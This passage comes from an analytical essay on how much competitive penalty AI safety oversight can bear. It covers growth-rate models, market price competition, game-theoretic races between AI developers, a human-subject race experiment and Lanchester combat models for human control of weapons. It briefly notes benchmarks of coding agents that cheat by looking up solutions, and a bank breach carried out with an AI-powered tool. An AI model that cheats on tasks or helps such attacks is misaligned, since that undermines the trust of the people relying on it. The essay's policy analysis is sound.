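The formula also lets a share shrink indefinitely without reaching zero, but many businesses have a minimum viable size. If a developer needs 5% of the market to cover the fixed cost of training its next model, it fails once its share falls below 5%. With a growth gap of 0.1, that happens after 29 years, while falling to 1% would take 46.

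A restrained actor can stop losing share once growth reaches a limit. Chevin describes two types of organism that grow at different rates but can reach the same maximum population. As the population approaches that maximum, the gap between their growth rates shrinks to zero and the slower type stops losing share. In a business, this would apply to oversight that only delays expansion, for instance by holding up approval of new data centres. Once companies have built all the data centres the market can support, the delay no longer reduces the restrained company's share. But if oversight raises the price of every unit sold, a cheaper rival can go on taking customers even in a full market.

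Finally, companies don't reinvest everything they earn. If both companies in the capital-heavy example paid half their surplus to shareholders, they would grow at 10% and 7.5%, and the restrained company's share would take 200 years to fall to 1%, instead of 108. The restrained company could close the gap in growth by taking the whole cost of oversight out of its dividends. It would then reinvest 10, the same as its rival, but pay its shareholders 5 instead of 10. This requires owners who accept the lower payment and don't sell to someone who would end the oversight.

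### Years and generations

A growth gap is measured per unit of time, and confusing the units can change a result by a factor of ten or more. Biologists often want to know how fast selection works per generation. *Analyzing and Modeling the Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron Lineages BA.1 and BA.2* multiplies a virus variant's growth advantage per unit of time by the length of a generation of infection to get its advantage per generation. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a generation is a deployment cycle, the time between releases of a system.

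Suppose restraint reduces a company's relative output by 5% in each release cycle, and the losses compound. The company's share then takes about 90 cycles to fall from 50% to 1%. That is 90 years with yearly releases, seven and a half years with monthly releases and less than two years with weekly ones. If restraint instead reduces relative output by 5% a year, perhaps because of an annual audit, the fall takes about 90 years however often the company releases a new system.

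The penalty compounds only if losses carry over from one release to the next, either because the weaker model slows the work on its successor or because lower sales leave less money for that work. A restrained laboratory whose model is always 5% worse than its rival's doesn't fall further behind with each release if both build on the same published research.

Some safeguards take a fixed amount of time, so they take up a larger part of each cycle as cycles shorten. *Disentangling genetic and epigenetic determinants of ultrafast adaptation* calculates this effect for cells that pause before they start to divide. The disadvantage of a longer pause, averaged over generations, shrinks as more divisions follow it. A two-week safety review before each release works in much the same way. If a company's output doubles every year but stops growing during reviews, one review a year creates a growth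 gap of about 0.03, and the company's share takes 173 years to fall to 1%. With twelve releases a year, reviews take up almost half the year and the fall takes 14 years.

### The required penalty

The growth gap that brings restrained actors down to a critical share within a given time follows from the first formula:

required growth gap = ln(starting odds ÷ critical odds) ÷ years

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the critical share is the share below which restrained actors can no longer control outcomes. The odds for each share are that share divided by everyone else's share.

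| Starting share | Critical share | Gap needed within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one third | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| 90% | one third | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.36 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The choice of critical share can matter as much as the choice of horizon. Forethought argues that, under superexponential growth, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading with the rest and eventually outgrow it. If the critical share is half, a restrained coalition that starts with 55% falls below it in about ten years at a growth gap of 0.02. If restrained actors instead remain influential until their share falls to 1%, the gap would have to be 0.48 for the same coalition to lose its influence over that period.

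To express the required penalty as a cost, reverse Peterka's formula and allow for profits paid out:

required cost per unit of output = required growth gap × capital per unit of output ÷ share of surplus reinvested

If all surplus is reinvested continuously, the capital-heavy company would have to spend about 15% of its output on restraint for its share to fall from 50% to 1% within 30 years. The capital-light company would need to spend only about 3%. For the same fall within ten years, the figures are 46% and 9%. But 46% is more than twice the capital-heavy company's entire surplus, so it would run out of money long before slower growth reduced its share to 1%.

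## How large a penalty markets punish

A costly safeguard can also reduce a company's market share more directly, by driving customers away. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike warns about a 10% performance tax because a seller that charges 10% more than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. The warning assumes that all sellers start with about equally capable models and that customers can switch easily. Where those assumptions fail, a 10% penalty does much less damage.

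A standard economic model gives a sense of how much less. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies it to firms that build products on a shared language model. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and prices settle at the level that sells everything. If one firm has higher unit costs than its otherwise identical rivals, the model's equations imply:

share of its sales lost = extra cost × *c* ÷ (1 − *c*) × (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ)

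The extra cost is a fraction of the rivals' unit cost, and *c* is that unit cost as a fraction of the price at which nobody would buy. There are *m* firms, and γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for perfect substitutes. With *c* at one half, a firm whose costs are 10% higher loses the following share of its sales:

| Firms in the market | Loosely similar products (γ = 0.2) | Fairly similar (γ = 0.5) | Nearly identical (γ = 0.95) |
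|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 13% | 19% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% | 46% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% | 91% |

Leike's warning fits the bottom right corner of the table, where ten firms sell almost the same thing, but not the case of two firms with distinctive products. The loss is proportional to the extra cost, so a 5% disadvantage halves these figures and a 20% disadvantage doubles them, up to the point where the firm sells nothing. At a 50% disadvantage, even the best-protected firm in the table loses 56% of its sales.

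A penalty hurts a firm less when profit margins are wide. If *c* were a fifth instead of a half, every figure in the table would be a quarter as large. But profit falls faster than sales, because in this model profit is proportional to the square of the quantity sold. A firm that loses 40% of its sales loses 64% of its profit, and with it much of the money it would have invested in growth.

The equations leave out the cost of switching suppliers. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on AI and switching would cost $600,000. A supplier that is 10% cheaper saves the customer $100,000 a year, so switching takes six years to pay for itself. With a supplier at half the price, it takes about 14 months. Switching costs can therefore protect a company from a small penalty but do little to protect it from a large one.

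Buyers also have to notice the difference. They see a higher price at once, but they may miss a slight fall in quality, and they usually can't tell whether anyone checks a supplier's AI. In Leike's example, users could see the difference. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses, and two rivals with fewer safeguards, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, spread more widely. As Leike acknowledged, the products also differed in other ways, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

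### How good a firm has to be

Economists have argued since the 1950s about how efficient a firm must be to survive. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, held that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their owners intended. A firm needs to do well enough against its actual competitors, not earn the highest possible profit, just as the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". On this view, a company can survive an oversight cost if its rivals waste as much on something else.

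Alchian also warned against reading too much into survival. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who took the early lead is level with the other again. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. Similarly, a few supervised companies that prosper for a decade would be weak evidence that supervision puts companies at little competitive disadvantage, unless we knew how many had started.

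Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in 1953. He argued that natural selection among firms helps to justify the assumption that they maximise profits (quoted in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). If he was right, any avoidable expense that brings in no revenue would eventually put a firm out of business. The economist Stephen Enke had already limited a similar claim to the long run and to firms in active competition, as opposed to isolated monopolies.

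Later theory has weakened Friedman's conclusion further. Blume and Easley report that Nelson and Winter derived the result he expected, but in a model with fixed prices and the same technology for every firm. When prices respond to what firms do, the most profitable way of running a business can change as the mix of firms changes, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Dutta and Radner found that owners who maximise their expected dividends take so much money out of the firm that a run of losses can bankrupt it. A supervised company with larger reserves might therefore outlast a more profitable rival.

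Friedman made the same kind of claim about investors. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) summarises his argument as saying that irrational traders consistently lose money and so don't survive. Yan tested the idea in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) with a model in which some investors are wrong about the economy's average growth rate. If investors are otherwise alike, the mistaken ones eventually lose out, but with realistic numbers in the model, the process was "excessively slow". Survival also depends on patience and attitude to risk, and a slight difference in these can let a mistaken investor dominate the market.

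Given Yan's result, it is risky to infer that a competitor with a known disadvantage will fail quickly. The result applies only loosely to companies, because an investor with a wrong forecast may lose very little in a typical year, while a company with higher unit costs pays them on every sale. But owners who accept smaller dividends to keep a company growing are a direct counterpart to patient investors.

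### Gaps that markets tolerate

Manufacturing offers better evidence on how far behind a business can fall. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) surveys studies that compare how much plants produce with the same measured labour, capital and materials. In US industries as narrow as saw-blade manufacturing (an example from Syverson's 2012 *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*), the plant at the 90th percentile makes on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th with the same inputs. In China and India, the average ratio is above five to one.

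A 5% penalty looks trivial if a saw-blade factory can stay open with half the productivity of another. We can use the US figure to roughly convert penalties into productivity rankings if we assume that the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve within an industry. A median plant that loses 5% of its output falls to the 42nd percentile. A loss of 20% takes it to the 19th percentile, where many plants still operate. A loss of 50% puts it below the 1st percentile, among plants so unproductive that few stay in business.

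Syverson also models why such gaps last. Efficient plants can't take the whole market, because their costs rise as they expand or because some customers prefer another product. Less efficient plants therefore stay in business at a smaller size, as long as they cover their fixed costs. Newcomers pay to enter before they know how productive they will be, and only those that turn out to be productive enough start producing. Cheaper entry raises the productivity a firm needs to stay in business, so a penalty is harder to survive where anyone can start a competing firm with a downloaded model.

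These gaps probably overstate how large a permanent penalty a company can bear. A plant typically keeps only 60–80% of its productivity gap from one year to the next, so between 8% and 33% of the gap is left after five years. Many of the least productive plants in any year's figures are having a bad year or have been mismeasured, and the penalty from a standing requirement for human approval wouldn't fade in the same way. Syverson adds that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country, period and industry that researchers have studied.

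Bad management is a closer comparison for a lasting penalty. Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen had interviewers score 18 management practices at over 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany by questioning managers, who weren't told they were being scored. Moving from the bottom quarter of scores to the top quarter was associated with a productivity gain of 3.2–7.5%. Many of the badly managed firms were still in business, which suggests that ordinary markets tolerate a penalty of about 5%, at least for some time. But worse-managed firms also had slower sales growth and were less likely to survive.

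This evidence doesn't settle whether a firm could survive a 20% penalty. Many manufacturing plants are that far behind, but a firm that could never catch up would be unusual among them. A 50% penalty would ruin a firm in most of these industries unless it had some offsetting strength.

### Prices and switching in the AI market of 2026

AI models of similar ability differ in price by more than Leike's 10%. In November 2026 the independent testing company behind Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compared three leading coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software:

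| Model | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 58 | $15.47 |

Fable cost more than twice as much as Neon for about the same score. Artificial Analysis published no sales figures with this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the more expensive models were losing customers. Artificial Analysis also didn't attribute any of the cost difference to safety.

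The real price gap for customers may also be much smaller. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* use the price per unit of text the model processes, although many customers have subscriptions. The benchmarks also leave out the cost of supervision and engineering. If an engineer paid $100 an hour spends half an hour on each task, the total cost per task is $56.86 with Neon and $65.47 with Fable, a difference of 15%. Fable would be cheaper overall if it saved the engineer a little over five minutes per task.

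A twofold difference can matter a great deal for cheaper work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. They built their test around fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, where they expect the best models to have the most impact. A company that sells supervised AI to chip designers could therefore bear a penalty that would drive it out of the market for routine customer service.

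Prices also change quickly. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in a general ranking in October, Google was offering it at half price, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Three weeks later Google released Neon, which scored slightly higher and cost 17% less per task than Carbon at its standard price. A developer that cuts costs this fast could offset a 10% penalty within weeks, but it would still be 10% behind a rival that made the same cuts without the penalty.

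The strongest sign that buyers respond to price comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They found that companies adopted them because of their cost, ease of customisation and performance close to that of the best models. Airbnb uses customised Chinese models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash, the food delivery company, had paid the Chinese developers anything, so revenue shares would include none of this use.

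Buyers chose Chinese models that were cheap, adaptable and good, but nobody measured how many would have paid 10% more for a safer one. The evidence therefore doesn't establish what Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will "as always" ignore security and safety in pursuit of a lower initial cost. Airbnb also runs its Chinese models on US servers, which the committees said substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

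Switching models is easy for some uses and slow for others. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, even though it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Alchian's rule that loss-making firms disappear doesn't apply while someone covers the losses. The House Homeland Security Committee describes leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing. An unsubsidised rival may face a price gap much larger than any difference in the cost of safety.

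### When safety brings in customers

The penalty can also be negative if buyers pay extra for AI that does what they want, as customers' preference for InstructGPT suggests. Leike thought most customers would probably have still preferred it even if OpenAI had put a lot more computing power into the models without alignment training, which are hard to use because they aren't trained to help. Content restrictions could add a penalty that the comparisons with InstructGPT didn't count.

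Buyers can now compare some of these properties before buying. Artificial Analysis publishes how often coding agents refuse a task on safety grounds and how often they cheat, for example by looking up the solution. A developer can sell its model more easily if it rarely cheats, but frequent refusals put buyers off. Neither figure measures how effectively people supervise the agent, so a supplier can't easily use them to justify charging more for oversight.

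Tsoy works out how much safety such a market would produce. In the full model, a provider trains a language model and sells access to competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then negotiates its access fee, decides how much more safety training to pay for, and sets its output. When a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays in lost reputation or fines. A firm's unit cost is

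*c* = *a* + *b* ÷ *n*^β

where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the cost of imperfect training, and β determines how quickly more data reduces it.

Safety lowers a firm's costs here, which reverses the effect of competition. The factor (2 + γ(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ) now magnifies the gain from a cost advantage, just as it magnified the loss from a cost disadvantage. Much of that gain comes from customers who leave other firms, so the industry gains far less than the firm does. With ten firms and γ at 0.5, the factor is 4. If β is also 1 and the firms do their own safety training, each does twice as much of it as would maximise the industry's combined profit.

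That comparison is with a coordinated industry, so it doesn't mean that more competitors make AI safer. Each additional firm leaves the others fewer sales over which to spread the cost of training. On the same assumptions, going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's safety level by a third. The provider may also invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit to its customers. Firms that use an open-weight model generally end up with less safety training in total, since no provider adds any for them.

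We can learn little from Tsoy's result about whether a market would tolerate an alignment tax, because the model assumes that additional safety training never makes the AI less useful. It also assumes that access to the AI doesn't let one firm drive out the rest, but selection arguments often depend on that possibility.

The largest omission is harm to people outside the transaction. Firms in the model respond only to harm that comes back to them as lost reputation or penalties, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. An extension adds uncompensated harm, but only to customers. Its result is ambiguous because safer AI causes fewer accidents per sale but also lowers costs, which increases sales and can add accidents.

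The House Homeland Security Committee describes a case of this kind from South Korea, where an attacker breached several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in the autumn of 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A travel agency that used the same model to answer customers would not bear the banks' losses unless liability or regulation made it do so. The harm from losing human control over AI would also fall mostly on outsiders, so customers' willingness to pay for a reliable chatbot gives companies little reason to prevent it.

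## How large a penalty a race between AI developers punishes

A developer that falls slightly behind in a market usually loses some of its customers, but in a race the first to finish takes the prize, so finishing a day late can be as bad as finishing a year late. The effect of caution then depends on how the delay it causes compares with the developer's lead. A laboratory three months ahead of its nearest rival can take two months for safety tests and still win. If the two are level, a single day's delay could lose it the race. Kokotajlo describes a race of this kind in his scenario of an abrupt breakthrough, in which a 100-day delay means losing control of the future.

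Developers don't know exactly how far ahead they are or how long the remaining work will take. This uncertainty reduces the penalty for being slightly slower, because a slower laboratory may still finish first by luck. Formal models of AI races differ greatly in how they treat luck, which is largely why they imply very different limits on how cautious a developer can be while staying competitive.

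### Paying for safety with position

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster. If μ is 5, going from no precautions to full precautions lowers a team's score by 1, a fifth of the maximum capability.

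A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. But it also runs a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

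safety level = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

or 1 if the formula gives a larger number. Teams therefore take full precautions as long as these cost no more than 1 ÷ (*e* × *n*) of the capability range.

| Number of teams | Affordable cost at full enmity (*e* = 1) | Affordable cost at half enmity (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% of the range | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |

Beyond these limits, teams choose less safety as the penalty for it grows. If precautions set five fully hostile teams back by 40% of the range, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

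When every team knows every capability, the limit depends on the leader's margin over the second team. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety level below the leader's by more than that margin. It won't try if the result would be so dangerous that it would rather let the leader win. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its margin divided by the enmity, *e*. That level equals the margin at full enmity and twice the margin at half enmity.

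This race is more dangerous when the teams know more about each other's capabilities or their own. For two fully hostile teams, where full precautions would set a team back by half the capability range, the formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety that it would not have without that knowledge.

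### When any speed advantage is enough

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a race in which luck does not affect the order of finish. Teams that skip precautions move *s* times as fast as safe teams. Each team that always skips them has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Teams tend to copy whichever approach earns more.

The average winnings per round below assume that the final prize is much larger than anything teams earn along the way. The unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs to finish.

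| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | ½ | 0 |
| Unsafe team | (1 − *p*) × *s* | (1 − *p*) × *s* ÷ 2 |

Two safe teams share the prize, but an unsafe team takes all of it from a safe one. In a large population, copying favours safety if the safe row has the larger total, which happens when

*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ (3*s*)

A population of safe teams earns more on average than a population of unsafe ones when

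*p* > 1 − 1 ÷ *s*

Yudkowsky's prediction that a careful project needs at least 50% more time corresponds to an *s* of about 1.5, which puts the two thresholds for the risk of disaster at 0.78 and 0.33. If the risk is between them, all teams would do better by being safe, but competition spreads unsafe development anyway. If it is below 0.33, unsafe development gives teams higher average winnings, not counting any harm to the public.

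Reducing the unsafe team's speed advantage barely helps safety. As *s* falls towards 1, the value of *p* above which safety spreads falls only to two thirds. Below that value, any speed advantage is enough for unsafe development to win. If both teams moved at exactly the same speed, they would share the prize and even a slight risk of disaster would favour safety, but an advantage of one part in a thousand gives the unsafe team the whole prize.

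The required penalty in this model is therefore practically zero for any risk of disaster below two thirds. This result depends on the winner taking everything, on a disaster leaving the prize unclaimed, and on a disaster costing a team no more than its winnings. Changing one assumption at a time and repeating the calculation gives these thresholds for safety to spread:

| Assumption | Slight speed advantage | 1.5 times as fast |
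|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| The runner-up gets a quarter of the prize | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After a disaster, a surviving rival takes the whole prize | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| A disaster costs a team twice its winnings | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Each change makes restraint easier to sustain, but a laboratory that thinks its own chance of disaster is 10% would still race in every row.

More competitors make restraint harder, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team. With five teams, safety spreads only if *p* is above 0.91 when the speed advantage is slight and above 0.94 when it is 1.5. If the race lasts so long that ordinary earnings outweigh the prize, safe teams can dominate even at a 60% risk of disaster, although the same risk would favour unsafe teams in a short race.

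Han and colleagues also modeled disasters that destroy the winnings of safe rivals, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. In the model, a safe team racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize, so it has almost nothing left to lose. The model therefore poorly describes a catastrophe that could kill the people in both laboratories.

### A prize that tolerates delay

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) treated the advantage of arriving early as a matter of degree. In the model, three laboratories race through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. In the main calibration, the laboratories choose 50%, finish in 18 months and run a 75% risk of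 catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%.

A large cut in a laboratory's research share delays it only a little. If a laboratory halves its share to 25%, it finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is small because Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the speed of progress, and that each laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, so a slower laboratory reaches each later stage with more computing power. By the same formula, cutting the research share to a tenth of its original level would delay completion to about 33 months.

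In the calibration, each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize against a given rival by about 1.08. If one laboratory halved its research while its two rivals carried on, it would fall four months behind, and its chance of winning would drop from 33% to about 27%. The prize is half of the industry's final value and the laboratories share the rest equally, so the expected value of that laboratory's stake would fall by about 10%, before counting any change in risk or the cost of waiting. In Han and colleagues' model, it would lose the entire prize by falling four months behind.

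Gan chose the factor of 1.08, rather than measuring it, so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, a share that is also an assumption. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The calibration shows that a race can be very dangerous even when the penalty for a short delay is small, but the size of the real penalty remains unknown.

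Laboratories race in this model both because each ignores much of the danger its speed creates for the others and because each wants the prize. Removing the contest for the prize would close 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If laboratories already took the whole danger into account, removing the contest would close only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%, so the contest accounts for most of the gap in the main calibration. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%.

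### How rivals respond

A cautious developer loses less if its rivals slow down too. Gan's model suggests that they would do so only partly. If one laboratory cut its research to the 0.06% of computing power that the common rule would set, its rivals would cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction if every laboratory followed the rule. The restrained laboratory would have only about a 1% chance of winning the prize. However, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the common rule's pace.

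Developers may also agree, openly or tacitly, to match each other's restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' maximum speed. If either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own full-speed progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the risk has the same size whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

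| Yearly risk while AI is ahead of safety | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β) | Firms race |
| Between the cutoffs | Firms may race or keep pace with safety |
| Above (1 − *g*) × α | Racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is |

Suppose α is 20% a year, β is 10%, and a cautious firm advances at half of full speed. The cutoffs are then 5% and 10% a year. If a cautious firm advanced at 90% of full speed, they would be 1% and 2%. Reducing how much caution slows firms therefore proportionally lowers the danger needed to sustain restraint, whereas in Han and colleagues' model it hardly helps. If the risk instead starts at zero and grows steadily as AI gets further ahead, racing can remain stable however little caution slows firms.

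Between the cutoffs, a small loss can decide what a firm does. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down gives the leader about 1.5% less than racing, so it races. But if the rival will also slow down once it draws level, the leader is willing to wait.

The threat of a renewed race can sustain restraint between these firms because an early lead doesn't decide the outcome. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found that a similar threat made no difference in their winner-take-all race. A team that starts safely and then copies its rival has already fallen behind by the time it responds, and it never catches up if both then move at the same speed.

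When the risk is between the cutoffs, restraint may survive only if firms reveal new capabilities soon enough. With a long delay, a firm could build a lead before its rival noticed. Secrecy has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what others do, so information can lead them to take more risks but can't help them enforce restraint.

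*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across a wide range of mental work. As more firms join, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

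A firm in that position gains little protection by leaving the race, even if the prize is no longer worth the risk. But in the same model, a firm that can credibly commit to caution leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, for small changes in speed, rivals slow down only if the prize is large enough compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless. Otherwise they speed up.

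### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play competing companies in a simplified online race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

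Unsafe choices also carried a risk of losing everything earned in the game, but only for players who won or tied. Someone who always played unsafe faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and someone who played unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and neither held. They expected participants to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 56% of the time at both levels, although 60% and 90% lie on opposite sides of the 78% threshold in Han and colleagues' model. In a group added later with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose it 64% of the time.

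The payoffs help to explain why a 90% risk didn't deter more people from unsafe development. Over nine rounds, the expected length of the game, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 points. But against an opponent who always chose unsafe development, a player who always chose safe would earn only 5.4 points, while one who always chose unsafe would earn 6.8 on average, even at the 90% risk level. A player who expected the opponent to choose unsafe development therefore had a small incentive to do the same.

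Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted, and the clearest was that participants tended to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one of the regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's unsafe move. This is an association rather than a measured effect, because both players' choices depended on what had happened earlier in their game.

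The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (*p* = 0.048, versus 0.113 without it). After a player's own unsafe move, the relationship weakened or reversed.

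The experiment can't show how large a speed advantage must be to tempt people to abandon safety, because unsafe development was always 1.5 times as fast. Han and colleagues' model predicts that, at a maximum risk of 60%, a 5% advantage would be as tempting as a 50% one, since either would win the race. Varying the speed would test that prediction. Every participant also had a rival and the same prize, so the experiment had no comparison group of people who could develop the technology alone.

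A laboratory differs from these players in ways that could make it more or less cautious. Its staff can object to a decision, and its investors may have years of profits to protect. But much of the harm from its mistakes could fall on people outside the company, whereas the players risked only their own winnings. The players could also see exactly how far ahead or behind they were, and they knew that the leader at the end would take the whole prize. AI developers have no agreed finish line. If a laboratory that delays can answer a rival's better model with a better one of its own a few months later, it loses some customers and revenue in the meantime. Its situation would be closer to the experiment's race if the first developer to reach some level of capability could use its AI to stay ahead of everyone else.

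## How large a penalty military contests punish

Hendrycks's wartime example assumed that a country without autonomous weapons would certainly lose to an enemy that had them. Whether the real penalty comes close to certain defeat depends on how much human control reduces an army's effectiveness, and on how much that reduction raises its chance of losing.

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat during the First World War. Let *R* be the number of units on the restrained side and *U* the number on the unrestrained side, where a unit might be a tank or a drone crew. Each restrained unit destroys enemy units at a rate *r*, and each unrestrained unit does so at a rate *u*:

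units *R* loses per hour = *u* × *U*

units *U* loses per hour = *r* × *R*

Multiplying the first line by *r* × *R* and the second by *u* × *U* makes the right-hand sides equal. It follows that one quantity stays constant throughout the battle:

(*r* × *R*²) − (*u* × *U*²)

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. In the table, each side starts with 100 units, and each restrained unit is less effective.

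| Loss of effectiveness per unit | Rival units left after a fight to the end | Rival's losses if the battle stops once the restrained side has lost 30% | Extra units the restrained side needs for a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 26% | 5% |
| 50% | 71 | 14% | 41% |

A side with a 10% disadvantage loses a fight to the end against a force of equal size, but 5% more units would offset the disadvantage. If the battle ends early, the two sides' losses are similar. Offsetting a 50% disadvantage takes far more units, though a state could offset even a 75% disadvantage by bringing in an ally of its own size.

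The law leaves out luck and assumes that every unit can fire at every enemy unit. Where terrain forces units to fight one against one, a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the extra units needed rise to 11% and 100%.

### Where the human stands

A person can oversee a weapon by approving each strike, by supervising it as it acts and stopping it if necessary, or by setting its goals and rules in advance. If a strike takes time *T* and approving it adds a delay *d*, a unit that needs approval for every strike keeps *T* ÷ (*T* + *d*) of its effectiveness.

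In missile defence, that fraction can be small. A missile flying at 900 metres a second that appears 27 kilometres away arrives in 30 seconds. A ship that can fire an interceptor every five seconds has time for six, but only two if an officer takes ten seconds to approve each one. A supervisor with a veto doesn't reduce the number of shots unless they intervene, but they have only seconds to notice a mistake. Rules set hours earlier, such as a zone in which the system may fire, add no delay.

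Most military decisions allow more time. Staff plan an air raid over minutes or hours, and governments choose weapons over years. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, so leaders who fear losing their own missiles on the ground are under severe pressure to decide quickly. But a state whose submarines would survive an attack can retaliate the next day, so it gains little by letting a machine decide faster.

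### Drone guidance in Ukraine

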